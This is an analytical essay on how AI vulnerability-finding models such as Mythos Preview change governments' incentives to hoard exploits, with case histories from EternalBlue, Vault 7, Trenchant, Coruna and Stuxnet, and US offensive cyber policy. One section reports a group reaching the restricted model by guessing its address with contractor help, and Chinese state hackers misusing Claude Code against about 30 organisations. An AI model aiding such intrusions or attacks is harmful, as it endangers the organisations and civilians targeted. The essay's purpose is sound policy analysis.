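Organisations around the world published about 3,800 flaws a month from January 2024 to March 2026, and over 10,000 a month from April to October 2026, according to Mosk's Project Glasswing study. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaw that people find.

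If the risk to a secret flaw had risen in proportion to this total, RAND's figures of 13.5% and 5.7% a year would now be about 33% and 15%. This estimate is crude because, before April, roughly a third of the flaws outside the Glasswing and Chinese companies came from three bodies that specialise in website plugins and small web applications, which are of little interest to most spies. New software also brings new flaws, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that the old ones are running out.

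Mosk measured how access to a strong model affected the makers whose products spies do care about. He compared 13 American companies that had Mythos Preview (the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms shut out, counting the flaws each published per month in the six months before and after the April launch. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, so the difference should reflect access to the model, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had moved in parallel in the months before the launch, and repeating the test with a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

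The companies with access published about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per company per month. The number of flaws of the most damaging kinds rose by about 150%. Flaws found by the companies' own security teams rose from about four a month per company to 32. Most of these were probably new discoveries, because the usual time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws from an old backlog would have waited much longer.

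The exact size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic chose the companies, and the Chinese ones are smaller and work under the RMSV. When Mosk instead used 26 large non-Chinese companies for comparison over a shorter period, the increase was about 40% and statistically weak.

Access to the model also changed where outsiders looked for flaws. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them, and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese companies' products. The model therefore probably made secret flaws more likely to be found even in products it had never searched.

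The pressure was uneven, though. Microsoft, Apple and Cisco now search their own products for flaws with strong models, while Chinese and Russian makers have to rely on weaker ones. A Chinese agency with a stock of Windows flaws has probably lost more of it this year than an American agency with a stock of Huawei flaws. This gives some support to the idea that whoever leads in AI gains an advantage in hacking, but the advantage depends on the leader's companies finding and fixing the flaws, and its spies could have it without showing more restraint than their rivals.

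The number of zero-days attackers used against the Glasswing companies' products stayed at about four a month, when it should have fallen if defenders were already emptying attackers' stockpiles. Mosk expects any fall to come late, because most of the zero-days attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch. With so few cases a month, even a large fall would also be hard to see yet.

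### The patching backlog

A flaw stays useful to a hoarder for a while after somebody else finds it, because makers and users need time to patch it.

Makers have so far kept up with the flaws they publish. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, passes them to makers and records when each maker was told. Glasswing companies fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users still shipped fixes for the Glasswing companies' flaws in a median of one day. This supports the premise that early access helps defenders, at least for the companies that had it.

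These measures leave out flaws that have been found but not yet published. Mosk estimates that access added only about 470 published flaws a month. At that pace, the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the programme's early weeks would take nearly two years to publish, though the partners may fix some without announcing them. Until a flaw is fixed, anyone with a comparable model could find it and exploit it as a zero-day.

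Users are much slower to install patches than makers are to release them. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that organisations take 243 days on average to patch, while attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws about three hours after publication, down from ten months five years ago. Factory control systems, hospital devices and home routers often lack the protection that large companies can buy. Some products never get a patch because nobody maintains them, and Ablon and Bogart call the flaws in them "immortal".

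AI also makes it cheaper to attack during the delay. According to Healey, Mythos Preview needed a few hours and well under $20,000 to build eight distinct exploits from known flaws. Bagnall concludes from this that it now matters more for everyone to patch at the same time.

When a state's secret flaw becomes public, the state can therefore often go on using it for months against a town council or a clinic, though not against a careful foreign ministry. If faster rediscovery leads states to rely more on known flaws, the easiest remaining targets will be disproportionately civilian.

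### What abundance does to a hoarder's incentives

An agency gives up less by disclosing a flaw when the flaw would stay secret for less time and a replacement costs little. Replacements look cheap. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel on equal budgets. The best model found 116 distinct bugs. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, and the cheapest of them, DeepSeek's, cost $11 per bug. Most of these bugs are presumably a long way from a working exploit. But RAND's group needed a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into an exploit, and Mythos Preview has done it overnight.

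The abundance of flaws is also an argument for keeping them. Ablon and Bogart point out that if there is usually another flaw to find, telling the maker about one protects users only modestly. That was reasonable when both sides searched slowly, but it is weaker now that outsiders are more likely to find the particular flaw an agency holds and a maker can fix flaws by the hundred. Much depends on whether the supply of flaws will run out. Healey imagines a "great cleansing forest fire" after which defenders have found and patched everything, and on that view each disclosure brings that point nearer. In Mosk's data, the Glasswing companies were still publishing flaws at a much higher rate in September, with no sign yet that they were running out.

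An exploit's short life also gives its holder a reason to use it. If the chance of losing secrecy is 5.7% a year, an exploit saved for a crisis has about a 75% chance of still being secret five years later. If the yearly chance is 30%, that falls to 17%. Ablon and Bogart already advised planners to count on any particular zero-day only in the short term. An agency that expects to lose an exploit can use it sooner and against more targets. It also has more reason to plant hidden access in advance, because that access can outlast the patch that closes the original flaw.

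An agency that can find another way in next week has less reason to rush to use any one exploit. But each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and when exploits were expensive and hard to replace, that risk was a reason to save them for the most important targets. An agency with hundreds to spare has no such reason, so its choice of targets depends more on its rules and the people who enforce them.

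The data so far show no rush to use flaws widely. The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese companies, because the Glasswing companies published many more flaws while the number exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month by the three-month mark. With numbers this small, only a change as large as a doubling would have been clear. CyberScoop reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI help for the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws.

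By contrast, the number of Glasswing companies' flaws with public demonstration exploits rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, a shortage of people to run operations has held them back, and AI agents could relieve that shortage. Healey cites the first documented ransomware attack in which an AI ran the whole extortion.

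These counts also capture criminal attacks better than espionage. They date an attack from when it became publicly known, and the longest window Mosk could use was three months. If a state responded to Mythos Preview by breaking into foreign networks in May and waiting quietly, its intrusions would probably not appear in the counts yet.

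## How well have governments guarded their exploits?

Estimates of how long a flaw stays secret cover only the chance that someone else finds it, but exploits can also be stolen. In the past decade, thieves have stolen exploits from the NSA, the CIA and a contractor that supplies Western intelligence agencies. North Korea and Russia used the NSA's stolen exploits in two of the most destructive cyberattacks so far.

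### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the owner clicking on anything. According to International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency reportedly used it for five years, and a former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), citing a Washington Post report, recounts that some former staff had worried about the tool long before it leaked.

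The Shadow Brokers, who had been publishing NSA files since August 2016, advertised a set of Windows exploits in January 2017 and released them on 14 April. The release contained several dozen exploits, according to Fortune (2017), and documents indicating that the NSA had broken into the SWIFT banking network in the Middle East. Many people believed the group was a front for the Russian government, but nobody has publicly explained how it got the files.

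The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen, according to the Post's account, which Goodin relays in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The press accounts give no exact date for the warning, but it must have come before 14 March, when Microsoft released a patch. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* calculated that the agency had at least 96 days' notice that the Shadow Brokers could release the Windows files.

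Microsoft's statements at the time are hard to reconcile with this. On the day of the release, it said that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the material. Late that night, it added that it had already patched most of the flaws (Fortune, 2017). Both statements could be true if the NSA had reported the flaw without mentioning the Shadow Brokers.

On 12 May, two months after the patch, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It reached at least 150 countries and crippled British hospitals, according to The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to 'Wanna Cry'*. In June, the Russian NotPetya attack used the same exploit.

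Many machines were still vulnerable because their owners had not installed the March patch. The owners had little reason to hurry, since NSA officials hadn't told the public how dangerous the flaw was or that thieves had a working exploit for it. Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a free patch only after WannaCry struck. NotPetya could also spread with passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could put an otherwise patched network at risk.

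Estimates of the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya are rough. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) attributes $10 billion to the two together, but a White House assessment reported in 2018 gave about that much for NotPetya alone. Estimates for WannaCry run from about $4 billion to $8 billion. The British government put WannaCry's cost to its health service at £92 million.

Techdirt blames the NSA, which seems to have used the equities process only once it could no longer stop the release. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, defended the agency, telling the Post that the NSA had identified a risk and that Microsoft "put out an immediate patch", according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. On that view, much of the blame belongs to organisations that did not install the patch. North Korea and Russia are, on either view, responsible for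 the attacks.

The late warning protected everyone who patched in those two months from EternalBlue itself. But if the NSA had told Microsoft when it began using the flaw, users would have had about five years to patch, and many would have replaced their computers in that time with ones that never had the flaw. The agency would have given up years of valuable intelligence, but the harm from keeping the flaw secret fell on others, including hospitals.

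### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA files that it called Vault 7. They described tools for hacking phones, computers and televisions. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers, had copied the files the year before. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child abuse.

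The CIA's internal review, parts of which Senator Wyden released in 2020, estimated that Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes. It found that staff shared administrators' passwords and that the hacking unit had prioritized building new tools over protecting its own systems. The reviewers thought that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the agency might still not have known.

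WikiLeaks withheld most of the working code, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. Still, the case is evidence against the premise that a lead in hacking leaves a state room for caution. The United States probably led every rival at the time, and its spies cut corners on security anyway.

### The Trenchant thefts

Peter Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, ASD, became a manager at Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies. From 2022 to 2025 Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

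Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. According to court records described in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025), Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices. He moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker under the name John Taylor. His contracts promised more than $4 million, including extra payments for keeping the exploits working.

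In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. That month it promoted Williams to general manager and had him oversee the internal inquiry. The only breach the inquiry found was that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. The company fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denied stealing anything. In June 2025, days before he met FBI agents about the case, Williams sold the broker another tool under a $500,000 contract.

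In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors wanted him to repay $35 million, based on his own estimate of the company's loss on two of the tools, but the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million. The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, which it said had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk. Williams had kept selling even after he recognised some of his own code in use by a South Korean broker.

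Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that US officials believe one of the people they sanctioned belongs to Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals. That doesn't establish that the gang received the tools. Prosecutors told the court that buyers could have used them to reach millions of devices, but they have not publicly tied any particular attack to the tools.

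Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Williams had sold those he thought least likely to do harm. The lawyer also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams meant the Russian government to have them, Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*. Even if all of this is true, the company's customers were intelligence agencies that needed the tools to stay secret. Governments that buy exploits depend on the seller's security as well as their own, and Williams stole these while running the company.

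### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) describes Coruna, a set of 23 exploits that could take over an iPhone when its owner visited a web page. It worked on iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023. The paper traces it through three sets of users in 2025. A customer of an unnamed surveillance company had it in February. By summer a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia had planted it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency.

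Google named no maker and called the route between these users "unclear". The security company iVerify calls the United States "very likely" the builder in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), though one line of the document states it as a fact. In a webinar, iVerify's cofounder Rocky Cole called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

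The strongest technical evidence links Coruna to an older spying campaign. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found that someone had used zero-days to hack its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the code and found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of one from that campaign. The details of the flaws were public, so other people could have written their own exploit. But Coruna's other exploits for the core of the iPhone's software shared the same code base, and its makers wrote two of them after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Kaspersky therefore thinks the kit came from one continuing project rather than from copied parts.

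This establishes a common source but not its country. Russian officials accused the NSA of Operation Triangulation, and they had an obvious interest in doing so. Kaspersky named no government. The notes in Coruna's code are in fluent English, which fits an American, British or Australian maker, or a commercial company with English-speaking staff.

The evidence linking Trenchant to the kit comes from two anonymous former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch that the company had built at least part of it. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, repeats their account and calls it speculation that Williams sold the kit to Russia. The timing is consistent with such a sale, since Williams was selling to a Russian broker before a suspected Russian group used the kit. But prosecutors have not named the tools he stole, and a surveillance company's customer had Coruna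 months before the attacks on Ukrainians, so it may have reached Russia another way. An American origin is likely and Trenchant's involvement is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that Williams was the source.

Whoever built Coruna, it has spread widely. By March it had compromised at least 42,000 devices, according to The CyberWire. In October *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) described attackers buying the expired web addresses behind old advertising and analytics code that thousands of sites still load, and using them to deliver Coruna and a similar kit. A month later *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that used exploits from the same two families against people in over 47 countries. Coruna doesn't work on an up-to-date iPhone, so the people still at risk are mostly those who update late or own old phones.

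### Losses by autocracies

In February 2024 someone who has not been publicly identified posted several hundred files from i-Soon, the Chinese contractor whose staff had discussed getting exploits from the Tianfu Cup. The files included contracts, price lists, product manuals and staff chats, and described hacking for the police, State Security and the military. They were mostly documents rather than working exploits, so criminals could do far less with them than with EternalBlue. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

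Other autocracies have had leaks. In 2019 an anonymous group published source code for several tools that Iranian state hackers used. In 2023 journalists published files from Vulkan, a Moscow contractor, that a source angry about the invasion of Ukraine had leaked.

The public knows of no Chinese or Russian loss as harmful as EternalBlue, but that is weak evidence that those governments guard their exploits better. The Trenchant case became public because prosecutors had to bring it in open court, where reporters could read the filings. A Russian or Chinese trial for the same crime would probably be secret. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks wanted publicity, but an American agency that stole a Chinese exploit would gain more by studying it quietly. Chinese hacking groups often share tools, so when a new group uses one, outside analysts can't easily tell whether it leaked.

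China may have more places where a flaw could leak, because the RMSV spreads reports among several state bodies and their partners. But strict surveillance of staff may deter people like Schulte and Williams. The known cases don't show which effect is larger.

### Is an AI exploit finder harder to guard?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online chat gained access to the model. The Next Web, summarising a Bloomberg report published two weeks after the announcement, said the group had guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that it also used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

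The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group had the model before CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks (Tech Brew, 2026). The group used the model as a service and did not steal its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off access. But the group apparently kept its access for two weeks, until journalists asked about it.

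A model meant for defenders is hard to guard because many organisations need access to it, whereas a secret stockpile needs far fewer users. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an intruder in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, roughly the number at launch, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 200, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is 63%. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk rises with every partner, and so do the benefits of finding and fixing flaws.

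Stolen model weights would also be harder to respond to than a stolen exploit. Once the NSA knew that thieves had EternalBlue, it could tell Microsoft which flaw to fix, and a patch then protected everyone who installed it. A state whose model weights had been stolen could not give a similar warning, because the thief could keep finding flaws that nobody had listed. The state's best response would be to search the same software with the same model and get the flaws fixed first. Project Glasswing does roughly this, but it takes months and depends on users installing the patches.

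A model is in some ways easier to guard than a folder of exploits. Its weights are probably far larger, so an unusual transfer should be easier to notice, and a thief needs expensive chips to run them. A company that hosts the model can also log every request. A stolen model loses its value as others catch up. Krishnan cites Anthropic's estimate that rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. For this reason, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting access only gains time.

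Hackers may not need to steal an AI exploit finder to use it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, its ordinary programming product, to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. Guarding an AI exploit finder therefore also means monitoring how legitimate customers use it, which an agency with a secret list of exploits doesn't have to do.

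An intelligence agency could avoid some of these risks by running its own model on an isolated network for a few dozen staff. It could also find exploits when it needed them and delete them afterwards, which would leave less for someone like Schulte to copy. The agency would still have to trust everyone with access. Trenchant's network was isolated too, but Williams got the exploits out on a portable drive.

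## How have democracies used their hacking powers?

Democracies have used their hacking powers mainly to spy. Far fewer of their publicly known operations were meant to disrupt or damage something. Most of those hit armed forces, a nuclear programme, a terrorist group or a propaganda office, and no one has shown that the code itself killed anybody. But democracies have also hacked their allies, and in several European countries spyware has turned up on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians.

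### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a self-spreading program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together under President George W. Bush, and that Obama had stepped up the attacks. Neither government has officially admitted this.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) found that Stuxnet reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from the operators. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme range from almost none to two years.

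Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits, an unusually large number for one target, according to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*. It also had built-in limits. It did damage only where it found an arrangement of motor drives that few factories outside uranium enrichment would have. An infected flash drive could pass it to at most three computers, and it stopped spreading on 24 June 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Smithsonian magazine that it felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had written or supervised it. Clarke had left government years earlier and was judging from the code, and no legal review has become public. The limits on spread may also have been meant to help the program stay hidden.

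The developers loosened those limits when the program didn't spread far enough. The earliest known version, from 2007 or earlier, spread only through infected project files for Siemens control software and used no Windows flaws. The June 2009 version also spread through portable drives, and the 2010 versions used more Windows exploits.

O Murchu worked out from Stuxnet's log of its own movements that every infection had begun outside the Natanz plant, as Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reported. People had previously believed that the program escaped from the plant by accident. The attackers started with ten machines at five related organisations and relied on the program to spread into the plant, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. Infections elsewhere were therefore a foreseeable result of the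 method, and they reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Iran had nearly 59% of the early infections, Indonesia 18% and India 8%, according to eWEEK. By mid-September 2010 Siemens knew of 15 customers who had found Stuxnet on their systems, and none of them reported damage.

The limits on damage worked much better than the limits on spread. The lasting harm came from the exploits, which criminals could copy once researchers had found them. In 2014, Kaspersky was still detecting attempts to use one of them on millions of computers.

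### Spying on friends

Files Snowden leaked in 2013 showed how much hacking the United States did. According to The Washington Post, American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets such as Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. One programme aimed to have hidden access to at least 85,000 machines by the end of 2013. Most of that access was presumably for spying.

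Other files concerned surveillance of allies and Americans. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. Obama promised in January 2014 to stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security reason. The NSA had also been collecting most Americans' phone records, which it got from phone companies without hacking. This was the programme that American institutions stopped. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended it the following month. Foreigners got Obama's promise and some new privacy rules, which a later president could withdraw.

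Britain's best-documented hacking operation targeted Belgacom, then Belgium's largest telecoms company and partly state-owned. Files published in September 2013 described how GCHQ had sent some Belgacom engineers to fake versions of pages they often visited, including LinkedIn, and infected their computers. GCHQ wanted to reach the equipment that handles calls for travellers using foreign networks. The company's customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament.

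Belgacom found the intruders in 2013, roughly two years after they got in. Belgian prosecutors later concluded that the evidence pointed to Britain, according to the newspaper De Standaert, but Britain refused to cooperate and nobody was charged. GCHQ is not publicly known to have damaged anything. But the engineers were not suspected of any crime, and they worked for a company in Belgium, a NATO ally of Britain and, at the time, a fellow member of the European Union.

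### Islamic State, a troll farm and Russia's grid

In November 2016 US Cyber Command attacked the media arm of Islamic State, the group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. In the operation, called Glowing Symphony, its hackers took over administrators' accounts, deleted files and locked the owners out. Some of the material was on rented servers in countries not involved in the war. The Washington Post reported that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to warn those countries first, while the Pentagon feared that a warning would leak. Islamic State put some of its material back up elsewhere.

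On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command briefly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that had run fake American social media accounts during the 2016 election. President Trump confirmed the operation in 2020.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because, he said, they would have killed about 150 people. Cyber Command still carried out a cyberattack that, according to The New York Times, wiped a database Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Hacking very probably saved lives in this case, because it gave the president an alternative to bombing.

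That same month the Times reported that the United States had been placing code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Trump called the report untrue and close to treason. If the report was right, the United States was pre-positioning code in a system that heats homes and powers hospitals, which it condemns China for doing.

### Hacking alongside bombing

Since 2025 the United States has used hacking mostly to support ordinary military force. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, listed Cyber Command among the organisations that had supported the strikes.

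On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that Trump credited "a certain expertise" with turning off most of the city's lights. According to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*, unnamed officials later told the Times that hackers had cut the power and interfered with air-defence radars. The officials said power returned within minutes in most places, though accounts of the longest outage, near the base where soldiers found Maduro, range from 36 hours to three days.

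CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that hacking caused most of the blackout. Photographs and videos show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and engineers who studied the images thought this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan digital rights advocate said few districts had lost power. One retired admiral suggested that hackers might have briefly switched off parts of the grid so that more missiles got through. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that hacking caused the blackout, and *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the hackers' contribution as fundamentally unclear.

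In Venezuela, the Americans used hackers to cut the power, which can be reversed, but they also wrecked a substation, which does more lasting harm. A senior Venezuelan official told The New York Times (2026) that the wider attack had killed at least 40 people, including soldiers and civilians. Any restraint the hackers showed made little difference to the death toll.

The United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran on 28 February. Cyber Command was a "first mover" in that war, according to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026). The phrase suggests that hacking came before the bombing, but it doesn't identify the hackers' targets.

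Cyber Command also has its own AI budget for the first time in 2026. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the command would use the strongest models it could get, even Chinese ones (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). Asked about civilian targets, he said that anyone training a model "to go hack an entire country" would know about that country's hospitals and schools beforehand, and that the command would test whether the model behaved as intended. He also ruled out letting a model attack without human control. These rules are sensible, but they come from existing military law and the command's own testing, and no outsider has published a check on either.

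### Israel's suspected attacks on Iranian services

Israel's hacking seems to have affected civilians more directly. In May 2020 computers failed at Shahid Rajaee, one of Iran's main ports, and lorries and ships backed up for days. The Washington Post reported that Israel appeared to have caused the failure in response to an Iranian attempt to interfere with Israeli water systems.

A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow has since claimed attacks that stopped fuel pumps across Iran in 2021 and 2023. It also claimed a 2022 attack on a steelworks and released a video of a fire on the factory floor. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, it said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, which has ties to the Iranian armed forces. It also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it. Many outside experts think the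 group works for Israel, which has not confirmed this.

The group publicizes its restraint. In 2023 it said it had warned Iran's emergency services in advance and left some filling stations working. A criminal gang would be unlikely to take these precautions, and they probably prevented serious harm. Still, most of the people who couldn't buy petrol were civilians, and the purpose of the attack was to inconvenience them.

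### Operations that officials called off

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners prepared to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple his government's finances. According to a New York Times article from 2009, the Bush administration never approved the plan because officials feared that the damage would spread to banks in the rest of the Middle East, in Europe and perhaps in the United States. They were less careful about attacking Iraq's communications, and that attack disrupted telephone service for a time in neighbouring countries that shared the same systems.

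In March 2011 the Obama administration considered breaking into Libya's military networks so that radar stations could not pass warnings to missile batteries. The Times reported that officials decided against it because they didn't want to set a precedent for Russia or China, could not settle whether the president would have to inform Congress, and probably had too little time to prepare. American forces attacked the air defences with cruise missiles and aircraft instead. The decision not to hack therefore didn't spare Libya an attack, and it may have led to more deaths if hackers could have switched the radars off.

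A much larger plan, called Nitro Zeus, would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy over its nuclear programme failed and war followed. The Times reported in 2016 that the American government had shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of 2015. By then, American hackers had spent years getting into Iranian networks.

No court or legislature stopped any of these operations, although doubts about Congress's powers played a part in the Libyan decision. Officials in the executive branch weighed the risks, mostly those to their own country and its allies. This restraint was real, but it offers little protection to a country whose systems aren't connected to anything Americans care about.

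### How Washington loosened its approval rules

Obama signed a secret directive on cyber operations in October 2012, and The Guardian published it the following June from Snowden's files, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*. The directive, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to American foreign policy, or a serious impact on the American economy. Harm to another country's economy counted only if it also led to one of these consequences.

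Agencies also had to get the consent of any country where they expected an operation to have effects. The directive allowed exceptions for military action the president had approved, for self-defence, and for cases where the president judged the need great enough.

But the directive also told agencies to identify potential targets of national importance and build the means to attack them. It noted that preparing an attack could take considerable time without existing access and tools, so even the strictest known American rules encouraged agencies to gain access to targets in advance.

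Trump withdrew the directive in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* describes the dispute. Supporters of the change said that reviews by many departments had delayed operations. Healey, who had worked on cybersecurity in George W. Bush's White House, warned that with looser controls hackers might hit the wrong target, set off a chain of failures, or unknowingly attack during a negotiation.

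A classified memorandum known as NSPM-13 replaced the directive. The Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (2022). A year after the change, a White House official said the new process was much quicker and had produced "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*.

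Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum containing the rules, Representative Jim Langevin said, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*. After reading it, though, he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Langevin had pressed for the memorandum's release, so his confidence is decent evidence that the text is less permissive than critics feared.

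The Biden administration tried to take back some of the delegated power. In 2022 the State and Defense departments agreed that diplomats should have more say over when to warn a country that American hackers were about to enter its networks. Daniel, the former White House coordinator, wanted more senior review for operations that were more destructive or more likely to set a precedent. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, replied that going back to the White House case by case would defeat the purpose of delegating. Biden had not signed the agreement when CyberScoop reported it. The memorandum evidently survived, because Katie Sutton, Trump's choice to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, credited it in May 2025 with enabling the department's offensive posture, according to DefenseScoop. The administration planned to review it again in 2026, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to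 revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, but no outcome seems to be public.

Other American policy has moved towards attack. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use offensive operations to "raise the costs" of aggression, and a counterterrorism strategy from May lists them among the government's tools, according to Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Hack Back* (2026) reports that a 2025 budget law gave $1 billion over four years to offensive cyber operations and cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. The cut weakens the argument that an American lead in AI gives time to patch, since civilian defenders do the patching.

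On 12 August 2026 Trump went further by opening offensive hacking to private companies. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), vetted American firms may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems on the government's behalf. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security run the programme and must review each operation and approve it in writing. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (2026), a legal briefing, calls the programme the first framework of its kind. An expert quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026) called it a "pretty big shift".

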